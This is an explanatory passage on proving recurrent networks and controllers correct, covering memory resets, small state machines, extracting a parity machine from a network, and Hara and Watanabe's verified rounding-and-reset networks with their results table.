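Resets can also help with systems that don't use recursion. For example, if a recurrent network replaces h with ReLU(h + x) at each step and is never reset, its output can grow without limit. If its inputs are at most 3 and it is reset after every five steps, a proof that the output can't exceed 15 within five steps covers a run of any length.

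A controller that resets its memory before every journey loses anything it recorded about a worn motor on the last one, and some of Kelly and colleagues' cart-pole programs failed without their memory. A reset also doesn't put a drifting cart back on its track, so a proof about the cart still has to cover the whole run.

Another option is to let the controller keep its memory but limit it to a few states. Suppose a pump switches on when a tank is less than 20% full, switches off when it is more than 80% full, and otherwise stays in its current mode. At each step the level rises by 1, 2 or 3 percentage points if the pump is on and falls by the same amounts if it is off. With the level in whole percentages, there are 2 × 101 = 202 combinations of mode and level, each with three possible successors. A model checker can check all of them almost instantly and show that a tank that starts half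 full always stays between 17% and 83% full.

At 50%, the level alone doesn't show whether the tank is filling or emptying, so a controller without the stored bit would have to switch the pump at one fixed level and would do so constantly. The approach doesn't extend to much larger memories, because adding one 32-bit register would multiply the 202 combinations by more than four billion. A small state machine also can't count without limit. Attaching a tape to it, as Eastwood did, removes that limit but makes the number of states unlimited again.

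### Extracting a state machine from a recurrent network

A recurrent network may behave like a small state machine even if its memory consists of ordinary numbers. Consider this network, which reads bits and reports 1 whenever h is above 0.5:

```
h = ReLU(h - x) + ReLU(x - 0.98*h)
```

The network starts with h = 0. An input of 0 leaves h unchanged, and an input of 1 replaces it with 1 − 0.98h. Four 1s in a row give h values of 1, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.04, so the network outputs 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the correct parity. If we group the values of h into "low" and "high" and record which group each input leads to, we get the two-state parity machine.

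The extracted machine is correct for strings of any length, but the network fails on some long ones. Each 1 brings the network's high and low values slightly closer together, and they approach 0.505, which is above the threshold. After 228 ones, the network outputs 1 when it should output 0. Tests with strings of up to 200 bits would show no difference between the network and the machine, so a proof about the machine would give false confidence in the network.

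*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026) mentions a general approach that Dana Angluin described in 1987. A learner asks how a system responds to chosen strings and proposes a machine. A teacher then either confirms that the machine is equivalent to the system or supplies a string on which they differ. When the system is a network, the teacher's part is the hard one because, by Moore's result, tests alone can never confirm equivalence unless someone can put an upper limit on the number of states.

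Rounding h to 0 or 1 after every step repairs the parity network. The network then has exactly two states, and checking two inputs in each state proves it correct for every string. But rounding makes training harder, because training works by changing weights slightly and seeing how the result changes, and a rounded value usually doesn't change at all.

Hara and Watanabe's networks combine rounding with resets. They answer questions about family trees and graphs, such as whether one point can be reached from another within six edges. Each call to the network's core resets its working values to zero, then performs exactly two rounds of calculation. The values that persist between calls are rounded to −1 or 1. Training gradually replaces a smooth curve with full rounding over the first 20,000 updates.

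After training, a program calculates the range of values the network can produce in every possible case and extracts a logical formula. In one network, the final value was about 15.39 for anyone with a father in the family tree and about −8.44 for anyone without one, so the value's sign always gives the right answer. A second check proves that this formula is equivalent to the intended one. Together, the two proofs cover family trees or graphs of any finite size, assuming exact arithmetic.

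This worked in 74 of 100 attempts on the ten main tasks and in 22 of 40 on four supporting ones. The failures were of two kinds:

| Task | Proved correct | Counterexample found | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a father | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reachable within four edges | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reachable within six edges | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Is a sister of | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Six of the ten networks for the sister relation made no errors on the data held back from training, but only one was proved correct. In a separate experiment on two graph tasks, feeding counterexamples back into training increased the number of networks proved correct.

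Hara and Watanabe also built new networks from ones already proved correct. The network for six edges combines one for two edges with one for four, much as a program calls functions. But its number of steps is fixed, so it can't determine whether two points are connected when the path between them could be any length. Cai and colleagues' addition network can call itself as often as the numbers require, so it doesn't have this limit.
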